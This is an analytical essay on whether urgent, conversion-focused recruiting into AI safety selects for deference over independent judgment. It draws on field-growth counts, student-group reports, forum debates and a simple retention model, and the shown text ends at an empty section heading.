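# Does intense recruiting into AI safety select for deference over independent judgment?

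## What the worry is and how people are recruited into AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, here mainly catastrophes such as human extinction. Many of its early recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. Others came from the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong whose members want to reason better and took an early interest in AI risk. Several organisations now work full time on bringing in more people. This work, called field-building or capacity-building, includes recruiting newcomers, training them, funding them and introducing them to one another.

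Some people inside and outside AI safety worry that urgent outreach aimed at converting people attracts and rewards newcomers who adopt the community's views quickly, and loses those who would have questioned them. The field would then have many people who can repeat its views but too few who can tell when those views are wrong.

This would matter less in a settled discipline. An engineer who trusts a table of material strengths takes little risk, because generations of engineers have tested it. AI safety researchers still disagree about threat models (step-by-step accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe) and even about whether their own work helps. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up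 its development. Outside checks are also weak. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the field moves too fast for traditional peer review to keep up. The field's own members therefore have to do much of the work of finding errors.

Most of those members are new. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations and estimates the staff of each, which gives about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. Readers objected that this method misses academics whose groups do not call themselves AI safety groups. It also overcounts in places. McAleese listed 25 staff at one Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought that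 perhaps a quarter of the centre's work counted as AI safety. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the exact totals are unreliable.

The number of people entering the field is large compared with either count. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026, about twice McAleese's headcount for the whole field a year earlier. Some of those fellows will attend more than one programme and many will not find jobs in the field, but even a modest bias in who enters could shape most of the field within a few years. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, puts the 2025 grants of the funder's capacity-building team at over $150 million.

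### The usual route in

A student usually starts with an introductory reading group, which is both a course and a recruiting channel. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes the student group's autumn 2026 version: eight weekly meetings, about ten participants and two facilitators to a section, free dinner, and no reading between meetings. The topics include threat models, technical approaches, policy and careers. AI Safety UCI, another student group, presents its eight-week programme as a first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research.

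Personal contact comes next. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), the organisers of two student groups describe growing in three months from about 15 students to a programme with over 230 applicants. They advertised partly through friend groups and direct messages. They introduced interested participants with technical skill to professionals in the field, and newer students often said such conversations were highly important in getting them more involved. The organisers also ran two retreats for 85 attendees in all, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). At each retreat, several participants said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or a related field. This is the organisers' own report, written soon after the events, with no comparison group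 and no information on how many plans lasted.

After that, many newcomers apply for a mentored research programme. MATS, one of the best known, matches scholars with mentors and says its main goal is to grow the field. Such a programme often gives newcomers their first research agenda, a plan of work based on a view of which problems matter and how to solve them. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects on offer at MATS and three other fellowships, and treats each as a bet by senior researchers on what to train the next ones in. The last step is a job. Members and alumni of MIT AI Alignment have gone on to places including OpenAI, Anthropic, the evaluation group METR and a US government centre for AI standards.

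Plenty of people skip steps, and mid-career professionals often arrive through online courses or career advice instead, so a decision by one career adviser carries some weight. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now believed that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, which left a "window of opportunity" before laws and norms were settled. It planned more headhunting and outreach to promising people, and little or no further research into careers unrelated to AI.

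In its announcement, 80,000 Hours called the move a bet, gave reasons why others might disagree, and said it still did not think everyone should work on AI. One critic nonetheless accused the organisation of "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate outcome to aim at on the way to doing good. That is a fair defence of having a focus, but it leaves open how newcomers are affected when they hear the adviser's conclusion before working through the comparison that led to it.

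### What makes recruiting intense

Recruiting counts as intense when it stresses urgency, aims to change people's beliefs or careers, and measures success by how many people make that change. Outsiders can observe each of these features without guessing at anyone's motives, and each comes in degrees. None of the recruiting methods described here has to be intense. An eight-week reading group, for example, can be slow and argumentative.

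The counting is the easiest to spot. To show the value of field-building, 80,000 Hours cites BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs courses on AI safety. It says over 7,000 people have come into contact with BlueDot, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. It reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can take credit for nearly 100 careers. (A thousand is also about the size of the entire field on the counts above, so either BlueDot has taught most of the field or the two figures define a "role" differently.) This is a reasonable rough estimate of extra recruits, but it counts a recruit who understood the case the same as one who merely went along with it.

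The clearest example of urgency and conversion is a pitch from February 2022. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Nanda (2022) proposed cutting the standard introduction to effective altruism to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within the speaker's lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, thought the usual moral philosophy about future generations was a distraction. He argued that under almost any moral view, accepting either number gave people enough reason to act, and that each further step in a strange argument risked losing them.

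The AI half of the pitch begins with the claim that engineers can probably produce general intelligence, since evolution produced it in the human brain under severe constraints, and that nothing suggests human ability is the ceiling. A second intelligent species would be among the largest events in history, and gorillas show how a less intelligent species fares. AI systems find unexpected ways to meet their objectives, and people find it hard to specify the right ones. Seeking power may also help a capable system that makes plans, whatever its objective is. On this argument, 1% looks like a cautious estimate of the risk, since all this might well happen within a lifetime. Nanda's own estimate was 10 to 20%.

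Nanda meant the short pitch to open a conversation of ten minutes or more, mostly about the points where the listener disagreed, rather than to make converts on the spot, and called scepticism on first hearing correct and healthy. In the same post, Nanda raised a version of the worry, conceding that a movement built on the pitch might miss the next important cause or "otherwise have poor epistemic health", that is, become bad at finding out what is true. Nanda accepted that trade-off for introductory material, but wanted people to think for themselves later on.

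Nanda wrote in the comments that a 1% chance of extinction, from a problem that fewer than 500 people worked on, seemed a sufficient reason to act. A reader replied that an important problem is not enough, because a person also needs grounds to believe in a plan that would reduce it. The reader pointed out that people in the field did not agree that most safety research lowered the risk, and that many thought careless work could raise it. This objection seems right. The shortened pitch leaves out the step where a newcomer would have to judge the field's own work, so someone who changes career because of those two numbers has to defer to somebody else about the plan, at least for a while.

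Other recruiters have worked differently. The Harvard and MIT organisers pitched alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also important. Career advice on Cold Takes, the blog of the funder and writer Holden Karnofsky, warns against rushing into a job that fits badly and against a "time to be a hero" attitude. So evidence about intense recruiting does not necessarily apply to all AI safety recruiting.

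### Deference and independent judgment

People defer when they hold a view, or act on it, because someone else holds it and without having assessed the reasons themselves. Independent judgment is the ability and willingness to assess those reasons and to reject the view if they don't support it. People in the field often call a view reached this way an "inside view". Someone who works through the case for AI risk and ends up agreeing completely with their mentor has still exercised independent judgment.

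People can defer about one thing and not another. A student who puts the chance of extinction at 10% because a respected researcher does is deferring about a fact. If the student then takes up interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, only because senior people call it the most useful agenda, the student is also deferring about priorities. Someone else could accept the researcher's probability but decide for themselves that global poverty or factory farming is a higher priority, a position that Nanda called justifiable while disagreeing with it.

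Deference about whom to trust is harder to notice. Whoever compiles a reading list decides whose arguments a newcomer will read and which critics count as serious. A participant might assess every argument on the list carefully and never ask who was left out.

The worry is usually described as a contrast between a quick acceptor, who agrees soon after hearing the case, and a questioner, who withholds agreement until someone has answered their objections. But speed is an imperfect sign of deference. A quick acceptor may have thought about machine learning for years before anyone pitched to them, and a questioner may be repeating a sceptical professor's objections. For the worry to hold, quick agreement only has to go with deference more often than not, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

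### Four claims inside one worry

"Intense recruiting selects for deference" runs together at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One worry is that an urgent pitch may appeal more to people who are ready to agree and put others off before they join. One argument illustrates this with two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, noting in its guide that the most capable people in an audience may be the easiest to discourage because they tend to have high standards and good alternatives. It also judges that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that people who never got involved are hard to survey. That limitation matters more than the judgment because the worry is about those people.

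Of roughly 130 people who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT reading groups in 2022, about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their update. A critic could take this as a sign that people who questioned the arguments left. The organisers suggested other reasons for the heavier losses at MIT, such as a late start, no office and fewer friends taking part together. They also noted that many people left before the popular technical material in week seven. Nobody seems to have recorded whether those who left found the case for AI risk less convincing than those who stayed, so the figure supports neither explanation. In a comment on the update, an organiser at another university wrote that a good chunk of their group's members remained unconvinced that AI posed an existential risk this century. These doubters had stayed, though the organiser responded by planning more material on that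 argument.

The claim about social pressure is different because it says that recruits change after they arrive. Someone joins with doubts, finds that friends, mentors and possible employers share a view, and comes to share it too. Nanda wrote that time spent among effective altruists made AI safety work feel more motivating and "high-status". Nanda was describing motivation and had clearly thought the arguments through, but the same rewards could influence someone who had not. The career changes after the retreats could reflect either social pressure or persuasion, since a weekend with researchers offers both company and good arguments, and someone persuaded by the arguments has not deferred.

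Finally, selection can happen through promotion, which determines who gets fellowships, jobs and a say over what others work on. People who question the field's views might join and stay in fair numbers but still have little influence. 80,000 Hours names sincere dedication to AI safety as the trait successful field-builders most have in common, partly because it inspires the people they are trying to reach. If organisations hire for this trait, the first people newcomers meet will tend to be convinced of the cause. Those people are not necessarily deferential, since someone can be devoted to reducing a risk and still think most current work on it is misguided.

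Of these, attraction and retention are selection effects in the ordinary sense, because the group comes to differ from the population it was drawn from through who enters or stays, without anyone changing. Promotion is also selection, but into the field's upper ranks. Conformity under social pressure is not selection, but it can produce the same group. Suppose that 100 quick acceptors and 100 questioners join a programme. If 60 of the acceptors and 30 of the questioners stay, the programme ends with twice as many acceptors as questioners. If instead 45 of each stay, and 15 of the remaining questioners gradually stop questioning, the result is also 60 and 30. It would be hard to tell these histories apart using a survey of current members, such as the one Coefficient Giving has run on what influenced people in the field. An organiser needs to know which one happened, because a different pitch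 might fix the first but would do little about the second.

Alternatively, the 15 may never have changed their minds. They may have stopped voicing their doubts because they valued a mentor's good opinion more than the argument, or because everyone else in the room seemed sure. The programme would still appear to have 60 believers and 30 doubters, even though in private it was evenly split. The field would then contain the knowledge that could correct a mistake, but each doubter would think they were nearly alone.

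## The argument that recruiting for quick agreement filters out questioners

The fullest argument that intense recruiting loses questioners is a post about student groups in effective altruism (EA), *Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022). Theo Hawking argued that some groups were driving away people the movement badly needed, because organisers were trying to produce as many committed members as possible. Hawking had avoided one such group at university, despite already knowing the ideas well, because its friendliness seemed a little too eager and other students said EA wanted to trick people out of their future income. Older effective altruists who reasoned well and never tried to convert anyone later changed Hawking's mind.

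The post is about EA groups in general, and AI safety was only one of the careers they promoted. But Hawking was criticising a way of recruiting, so the argument applies to any AI safety group that recruits the same way.

### How the argument runs

The argument starts with how organisers measure success, which in 2022 many groups did by counting "highly engaged EAs", or HEAs. A commenter in *What is a HEA* quotes the definition from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups: HEAs care impartially about others, think very carefully about how best to help, and take significant action, most likely through their careers. Someone who merely went along with the arguments wouldn't qualify. Organisers also used looser definitions. *A model for engagement growth in universities*, a post on how student groups could produce more HEAs, applies the term roughly to people who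 put most of their energy into EA's cause areas. This definition omits careful thinking, perhaps because organisers can't easily tell how someone decided to change career, only that they did.

Hawking explained the danger with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The people who set strategy wanted a larger movement that also reasoned and cooperated well, but a student a year into university heard only that they should make other people enthusiastic and have more highly engaged EAs to show by the summer.

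A former CEA manager, hbesceli (2026), writes in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that when CEA made grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021, it judged them mainly by cases in which a member had gone on to a potentially high-impact job. Organisers often gave members one-to-one career advice, so their own funding could depend on what the members they advised decided. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, but finds it hard to tell what effect it had.

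A commenter on *sofiiaf's quick takes*, a forum thread, said the label has since gone out of fashion. But the counting continues. In *CEA is growing again* (2026), CEA reported that 25% more people engaged with it in 2025, and a new staff member commented that assessing its effect on careers and donations was a top priority. 80,000 Hours used the same kind of measure for BlueDot's courses.

Hawking had seen organisers use methods that such a target encourages. They introduced EA from prepared scripts and recorded details of their conversations with students in contact databases like those sales teams use, sometimes without asking them. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. Hawking saw these as signs that organisers were persuading people of conclusions instead of explaining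 ideas and teaching useful ways to think.

Two invented students, Alice and Bob, then attend the first session of an introductory course. Alice has talked to communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and other people with strange ideas. She expects anyone with a new view of the world to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, since they have had help from professors and she is an undergraduate. She therefore doesn't treat her failure to refute an argument as a reason to accept it. She disputes some of the assumptions, and the facilitators thank her, don't really answer, and carry on building on those same assumptions. She is unimpressed. (This part comes from life: a friend of Hawking's had the same experience on a real course.)

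Bob has come to university without much direction and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him. If they are right, he can be a good person with important work and a close group of friends who share his values. He isn't sure the arguments are right and doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong, but he wants them to be true.

An organiser whose job is to produce ten more HEAs will be tempted to spend the next hour talking with Bob about how he could run a group himself, and to leave Alice's questions about moral philosophy for another day. Hawking accepted that this might be the right choice on any single occasion. But if every group makes that choice, the movement gradually fills with people like Bob.

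Recruiters also tend to produce recruiters like themselves. Hawking imagined a method that yields ten HEAs a year, two of whom can then use it themselves. If every organiser stays on, one organiser becomes 27 by the fourth year, and together they bring in 270 people that year. A slower method, invented here for comparison, yields five recruits a year, one of whom becomes an organiser, so by the fourth year it has eight organisers and brings in 40 people. Both methods start with one organiser, but the fast one supplies 87% of the fourth year's recruits, even though nobody has decided that it is better.

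Finally, organisers can't easily see whom they have lost, since people who walk out of an introductory talk rarely explain why. In a comment on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a Cambridge organiser described overhearing about ten groups of three at a freshers' fair call EA a cult after visiting its stall. The organisers heard this only because an affiliated stall was further along the route.

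### Whether AI safety is an exception

Hawking conceded that trying to win people over completely broadly makes sense in AI safety, on the grounds that one person who does the research is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think the subject is important but not important enough to change careers for. In a field like government, though, a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered EA's ideas might do more good than one fully committed colleague, so a group that counts only the committed could be aiming at the wrong thing.

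The concession resolves Hawking's complaint that organisers neglect people who would help without joining fully, but not his complaint that they win over the wrong people. Hawking argued that a few AI safety researchers have far more impact than the rest, and that those few all reason unusually well. A recruiter who accepts worse reasoning in exchange for more researchers may therefore be giving up the best ones. Hawking added that most groups in history have been wrong about something significant, including groups of scientists who sincerely wanted the truth. EA is probably wrong about something too, so it needs to avoid putting off the people who might notice.

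Hawking offered no evidence that the best researchers all reason unusually well, though the claim is plausible. A commenter with the same worry similarly argued that people who immediately think of a sensible objection to an introductory argument seem exactly the kind who could make progress on alignment. But the argument also depends on zealous outreach losing these people in particular, and that doesn't follow from their being good at reasoning. Some of them may have read about AI risk for years before meeting an organiser, and a clumsy introductory session would hardly matter to them.

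### A model with invented numbers

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a filter like this could change the make-up of a field, although all the numbers in the model are invented.

Suppose 100 newcomers start an introductory course, of whom 70 are quick acceptors and 30 are questioners. A conversion-driven course keeps 40% of the acceptors and 10% of the questioners. A slower course, which spends more of its time on objections, keeps 30% of the acceptors and 25% of the questioners. The last row of the table shows the conversion-driven course with 250 newcomers instead of 100.

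| Course | Newcomers | Acceptors who stay | Questioners who stay | Total who stay | Questioners' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion-driven | 100 | 28 | 3 | 31 | 10% |
| Slower | 100 | 21 | 7.5 | 28.5 | 26% |
| Conversion-driven, wider reach | 250 | 70 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 10% |

If each course starts with 100 newcomers, the slower one keeps far more questioners but slightly fewer people overall, 28.5 compared with 31 for the conversion-driven course. An organiser who looked only at the totals would decide that the conversion-driven course worked better, which is a simple example of Goodhart's law. We can learn little from retention figures like those from Harvard and MIT, because many different pairs of pass rates would give the same total.

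The general rule is easiest to see in odds. Questioners start at 30 to 70. Each stage multiplies those odds by the questioners' pass rate divided by the acceptors' pass rate, so after n identical stages:

odds of questioners to acceptors = (30 / 70) × (10 / 40)ⁿ

One conversion-driven stage divides the odds that a recruit is a questioner by four, to 3 to 28. The usual route into AI safety has several stages, and if a second one filtered people the same way, 0.3 questioners would remain among 11.5 people, or 2.6%. The slower course multiplies the odds by 25/30 each time, so questioners would still make up 23% after two stages. It would take nearly eight slow stages to change the mix as much as one conversion-driven stage does.

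The repeated filter is also the weakest part of the model, because it assumes, probably wrongly, that the questioners who survive one stage are as easy to put off as those who left. If the three who stayed don't mind zealous organisers, and all three stay again while the acceptors keep leaving at the old rate, the second stage ends with 3 questioners among 14.2 people, and their share rises to 21%. Real stages probably fall between these two cases, so the fall to under 3% is not a forecast.

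### A share of questioners or a number of them

Defenders of intense recruiting have a good reply, shown in the last row of the table. Fast methods tend to be easy to scale, as Hawking agreed. If the conversion-driven course reaches two and a half times as many people as the slower one, it ends with the same number of questioners and 49 more acceptors. The required multiple is the slower course's pass rate for questioners divided by the conversion-driven course's, 25/10, and the acceptors don't affect it.

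In that case, the field may have lost nothing. If its progress depends on a few exceptional researchers who work mostly alone, it needs a certain number of questioners, and the extra acceptors do no harm and may do a lot of useful work. This is a problem for Hawking's argument, because the claim that a few researchers matter far more than the rest is about how many of them the field has. On its own, that claim gives no reason to object to a zealous course that reaches enough people.

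The share of questioners matters if a field catches its mistakes in ordinary meetings, because only the people present can notice them. If three people drawn at random from those who stayed have to judge a research proposal, the chance that at least one is a questioner is 60% after the slower course and 26% after the conversion-driven course, however many people the latter reached. A field can partly make up for a low share by choosing critics deliberately, but somebody has to know who they are and want to hear from them. The share probably matters more in AI safety than in most fields, since its own members do so much of the checking.

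Reaching more people also means losing more questioners. The course with 250 newcomers loses 67.5 of them, three times as many as the slower course with 100, and some will tell their friends what they thought of it. One commenter asked how many people with a slightly worse opinion of EA would cancel out one new highly engaged EA of average ability. If the people who hear bad reports are mostly other questioners, fewer than 30 of the next 100 newcomers will be questioners, and the faster course will have to reach more than two and a half times as many people as the slower one to keep the same number of questioners.

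Short timelines are a reason to hurry, but they don't justify judging recruitment by the number of people recruited. Arden Koehler, in a reply to hbesceli, wrote that people who expect advanced AI soon feel they have less time for debate, and that it is legitimate for them to act despite a lot of uncertainty. A commenter on Hawking's post agreed that fast growth does a lot of good if AI is close, but doubted that organisers were growing the right thing. The commenter suggested that if growth brings in many of the wrong people, it might be better to double the number of top AI safety researchers every 18 months than to double the number of HEAs every 12 months.

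### Quick agreement and persistent outreach

In the model, quick acceptors count as people who don't think for themselves, but some of them plainly do. Suppose that 20 of the 70 had worked through the case for AI risk before they arrived. If all 30 questioners are also independent thinkers (a generous assumption), then half of the newcomers are. After the conversion-driven course, 11 of the 31 people who stay are independent thinkers, or 35%. After the slower course, 13.5 of the 28.5 who stay are, or 47%. The conversion-driven course still does worse, but the gap is much less alarming than the original one between 10% and 26%.

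The pass rates could also be wrong enough to reverse the result. Questioners need time to get their objections answered before they agree. They get few answers from a polite poster, but an organiser who believes that the future of humanity is at stake may keep inviting a sceptic to coffee until they have discussed every objection. If this raised the questioners' pass rate from 10% to 40%, the course would no longer filter them out, and above 40% it would favour them.

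The few cases in the comments don't settle this. A mid-career data scientist had known about EA for about three years before signing up for an introductory course, and credited a partner committed to EA whose judgment she had come to trust. Another commenter was "very put off" by EA at college and slowly came back. Together with Hawking's own story, these accounts suggest that a first refusal often isn't final. But Hawking and the data scientist changed their minds through long acquaintance with people they respected, and repeated pitches played no obvious part. These cases are also unrepresentative, because people who left for good don't usually comment on the movement's forum.

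The story combines two differences between Alice and Bob. She judges arguments more carefully, and he has a greater need for purpose and friends. But a lonely student can also reason well. James worked at the Global Challenges Project, an organisation that supplied student groups with ready-made talks. He recalled feeling disillusioned and distant from other students before he met effective altruists, whose seriousness inspired him. He later wrote one of the most careful replies to Hawking, in which he advised organisers that it was not their job to make anyone agree.

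### What might be doing the filtering

Even if questioners do leave, the target may not be the reason. James agreed that organisers concentrate on people who already agree with them, but he attributed this to lack of time. He said most organisers were overstretched students with a few hours a week for the group, and that talking to people who agree is easier. In his experience, most groups were too small and chaotic to optimise well for anything, and CEA's definition was too vague to put much pressure on them. He concluded that student groups should get more resources so that their organisers would have time for people like Alice.

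James invited anecdotes to the contrary, and hbesceli's account of the grants programme, from four years later, is one. It shows that at least some funding depended on where members ended up, but not that organisers behaved differently as a result. Both explanations could easily be true, in which case dropping the target would remove only part of the filter.

Another commenter described a filter that can operate without a target or a shortage of time. Effective altruists try to select for good reasoning, but if they judge a newcomer's reasoning by whether they themselves think the newcomer's arguments are good, they would in practice select for deference while sincerely believing they were selecting for independent thought. This filter may be the most worrying one for AI safety, because the field has few settled answers that an interviewer could use to check a candidate's reasoning.

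Another participant, who had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for jobs and funding in EA, said that the main concern was usually how a person thinks, and that commitment to EA was mostly treated as a basic requirement. Someone who had seen about five such cases replied that the standard seemed lower for people hired to build groups, where friendliness, productivity and familiarity with EA stood out more. The first of the two partly agreed. If this is generally true, the movement may be choosing the people who recruit its researchers for friendliness rather than for the independence it looks for in the researchers themselves.

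Commenters disagreed about the scripts and databases. A community organiser with about five years' experience, who had also run recruitment for a sorority, said that scripted conversations and contact lists were standard practice in student societies, and suspected that EA groups were just using them badly. Others saw nothing wrong with a standard introductory talk. But the fact that these tools are common is weak evidence about whether they filter out questioners, because a sorority doesn't depend on its members to find flaws in its founding arguments. The evidence that scripts do repel questioners is mostly Hawking's own reaction and those of several friends, one of whom said he would "run far" from any group that tried to recruit him that way.

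A commenter objected that critical people may not mind persuasion as such, and preferred someone who openly said "I want to persuade you" and then gave an argument. On this view, the facilitators' mistake was that they had no answer for Alice. This seems at least half right. She would probably have come back if they had answered her, or had admitted they couldn't and found someone who could. If the commenter is right, an organiser who knows the subject can also aim to change minds without losing questioners. But CEA's programme for new university groups asked that at least one organiser have spent a minimum of about 25 hours engaging with EA ideas, and few people can answer a good objection to the case for AI risk after 25 hours.

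### Other stories that fit as well

The participant who did most to challenge the evidence called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and proposed two more students: Cindy, a bright, independent sceptic whom EA attracts, and Dennis, an aimless believer who goes to another stall at the freshers' fair. This pair is at least as plausible as the first. A movement that invites criticism and argues about strange ideas might well appeal to people who like to argue, and a student who wants friends and a purpose can find both in a church or a rowing club, which would require much less reading. The same commenter added that organisers who worked hard to seem less like a cult might also put talented people off.

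Hawking could still be right, because the example of Cindy and Dennis is invented and can't establish whether recruiting for quick agreement filters out people who question or people who defer. Answering that requires data on real recruits, like the data Eileen Barker collected on people who encountered the Unification Church.

A survey of people who had pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities offers some support for Cindy. *Other data*, a collection of research on giving, reports that the survey covered 536 people and that the pledgers scored higher than other people from the same countries on actively open-minded thinking. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* describes this as a willingness to revise beliefs in light of new evidence, and says the researchers measured it with a questionnaire. People may overrate their own openness, and pledging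 money is not the same as working on AI safety. The study also didn't compare ways of recruiting. One commenter on Hawking's post pointed out that EA's ideas could attract unusually careful thinkers while some of its methods drive some of them away. EA's members would then be more open-minded than the public, but less so than if those thinkers had stayed.

*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* (2022) criticizes the argument more generally, listing the belief that EA selects for uncritical people among several that the community accepted too easily because of an appealing theory and some anecdotes. Its author, who had trained in economics, mainly compares these beliefs to one about the minimum wage. Employers hire until another worker costs as much as that worker brings in, so a higher minimum wage should reduce employment. According to the author, most economists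 believed this until the 2000s, based on both theory and statistics, and it turned out to be wrong. Another example is a selection argument much like Hawking's: people with few ties and poor prospects at home are the most likely to emigrate, so immigration should raise crime. If economists can be wrong with thousands of data points, a theory of student recruiting based on a handful of conversations deserves much less confidence.

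Commenters objected that several of the examples were straw men that few people would find intuitive. The warning still seems sound, and it applies to Cindy and Dennis as much as to Alice and Bob.

One believer replied that the belief came from talking to students and organisers, not from a neat theory. Some organisers had told this person that a first conversation should aim to get the newcomer to another event, even if good reasoning suffered somewhat, because people who became excited about doing good would learn to care about good reasoning later. The believer had seen no evidence for that beyond the hunches of fairly new organisers. An organiser at Columbia later published a related complaint. The warning's author had organised a university group for two years and had found that the people who got involved were curious and good at critical thinking. The author also admitted to leaving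 animal welfare out of first conversations, because it was the topic that put most people off. Leaving it out clearly brought more people in, and the author wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving up the practice.

The author also argued that most interventions have little or no effect, so changing how groups recruit probably wouldn't change how well their members reason. The believer asked whether the same reasoning should apply to university outreach itself. An organiser who is confident that an eight-week course redirects careers can't dismiss its possible side effects by saying that courses rarely change anything.

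Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, has asked for evidence of where its methods harm the community. A group could provide some by measuring the two pass rates directly. It would ask newcomers at the start how convinced they were and what objections they had, then follow up with everyone, including those who left. Randomly assigning newcomers to a faster or slower course would give stronger evidence. If the true pass rates for questioners were 10% and 25%, the study would need about 100 questioners on each course by a standard calculation, or roughly 650 newcomers in all if 30% of them are questioners. No single student group could manage that in a year, but BlueDot has already been in contact with more than ten times as many people.

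## When deference helps a research field and when it harms it

A course that keeps mostly people who quickly accept its arguments harms AI safety only if their deference makes the field worse at its work, and much deference makes it better. The case for working on AI risk draws on machine learning, economics, philosophy and the politics of several countries. No researcher can check every claim in those subjects that their work depends on and still have time for research.

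### Why it often makes sense to defer

Suppose two equally able researchers have heard all of each other's arguments, but one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% and the other at 10%. A bystander who knew nothing else would have no reason to favour either estimate, and would do best to pick a number in between. Advocates of epistemic modesty think people should give their own opinion no more weight than an equally good judge's, because an opinion isn't more accurate for being one's own. They therefore believe the two researchers should also pick a number in between.

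The advantage of averaging people's judgments grows with the number of people. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average will typically be about a tenth of any one person's. If the others also know more, a modest person moves most of the way to their view. A student who spots a simple flaw in a well-known argument should at least consider that people who have spent ten years on it have spotted the flaw too.

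Newcomers therefore have the most reason to defer, and should defer less as they learn. Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, compared this to trusting a car mechanic. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours on cars may know more than the mechanic about a rare part. Savoie thought a newcomer who had read one book was right to donate wherever a full-time charity evaluator recommended. But Savoie considered it a waste when someone with years in the movement spent dozens of hours investigating unusual opportunities and then left the decision to professional grantmakers.

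Stefan Schubert replied that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that most people put far too much weight on their own beliefs, and that effective altruists do this less than they used to but probably still too much. Savoie answered that the hours someone has spent thinking about a question are a somewhat useful guide to whether they are right, but that people often consider little else. An institute may hire people who already share its outlook, and many people assume that someone has examined a question more carefully than anyone has. Savoie also pointed to projects that had succeeded after experienced people advised against them. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in a fraud scandal five months after Savoie's reply. The experienced people were right in that case, and deferring to them would have avoided a lot of trouble.

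Coordination is another reason to defer, and it doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs. A team of 50 can't reconsider its research agenda every week. An engineer can build what the team has decided on while privately thinking another design would be better, as people do in most jobs. Organisations that dislike giving orders may instead pressure their staff to share the leaders' beliefs, which coordinates people less well and harms their judgment more.

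Deferring to experts is hard when they disagree. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) describes a newcomer's attempt to work out when AGI would arrive by deciding whom to trust. Forecasting platforms, machine learning professors and well-known figures in AI safety gave different answers, so even choosing whom to trust took judgment. The writer half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around the result. The writer ultimately decided that choosing a source deliberately was better than following one blindly, and that understanding the arguments was better still.

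Averaging estimates can also waste evidence, as a commenter on Savoie's post showed with the example of two people who start from the same estimate and then learn different things. If both start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%, averaging leaves them at 70%. But each piece of evidence favours the conclusion by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, or about 84%. To work this out, the two people have to ask each other what they know as well as what they conclude.

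### What a borrowed view leaves out

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris described accepting the case for AI safety research almost as soon as he heard it. The argument was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it, so trying to find out might be valuable. He later noticed how much he had taken for granted. AI systems might gain power gradually, another technology might transform the world first, or useful safety research might be impossible until people knew how developers would build advanced AI.

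Shlegeris thought all these objections had good answers and was still convinced ten years later, so he didn't regret agreeing quickly. The mistake was treating a sketch of an argument as a complete one. He compared this to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, where a mathematician can type "sorry" to have a step accepted without proof for now. People who act on an argument they haven't fully checked should know which steps they have yet to check.

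People who defer need to know the reasons behind the advice they follow, or they won't know when to change their minds. A student might take up an agenda because a mentor recommends it, when the mentor recommends it only because AGI seems likely within three years. If new evidence points to fifteen years, a student who doesn't know the mentor's reason will carry on with the agenda. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, writes that a deferred opinion comes without the detail that produced it, so its holder can't apply it well or update it correctly. People who plan to defer anyway also have less reason to look for new information.

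Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project, if it went as well as possible, would make powerful AI easier to align. The researcher hadn't really thought about it. This is only one conversation, but it shows how someone can do skilled work on a problem while leaving others to work out why it is worth working on.

Deference may also strengthen the filter that Hawking described. Shlegeris thought newcomers noticed when effective altruists couldn't explain the arguments for their own beliefs, and that this put off the people who cared most about examining claims carefully. If he is right, a group that has recruited many people like Bob will have fewer members who can answer Alice's questions, so it will lose more people like her. This would make a small initial bias grow, though nobody has measured the effect.

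### Mistakes that everyone makes together

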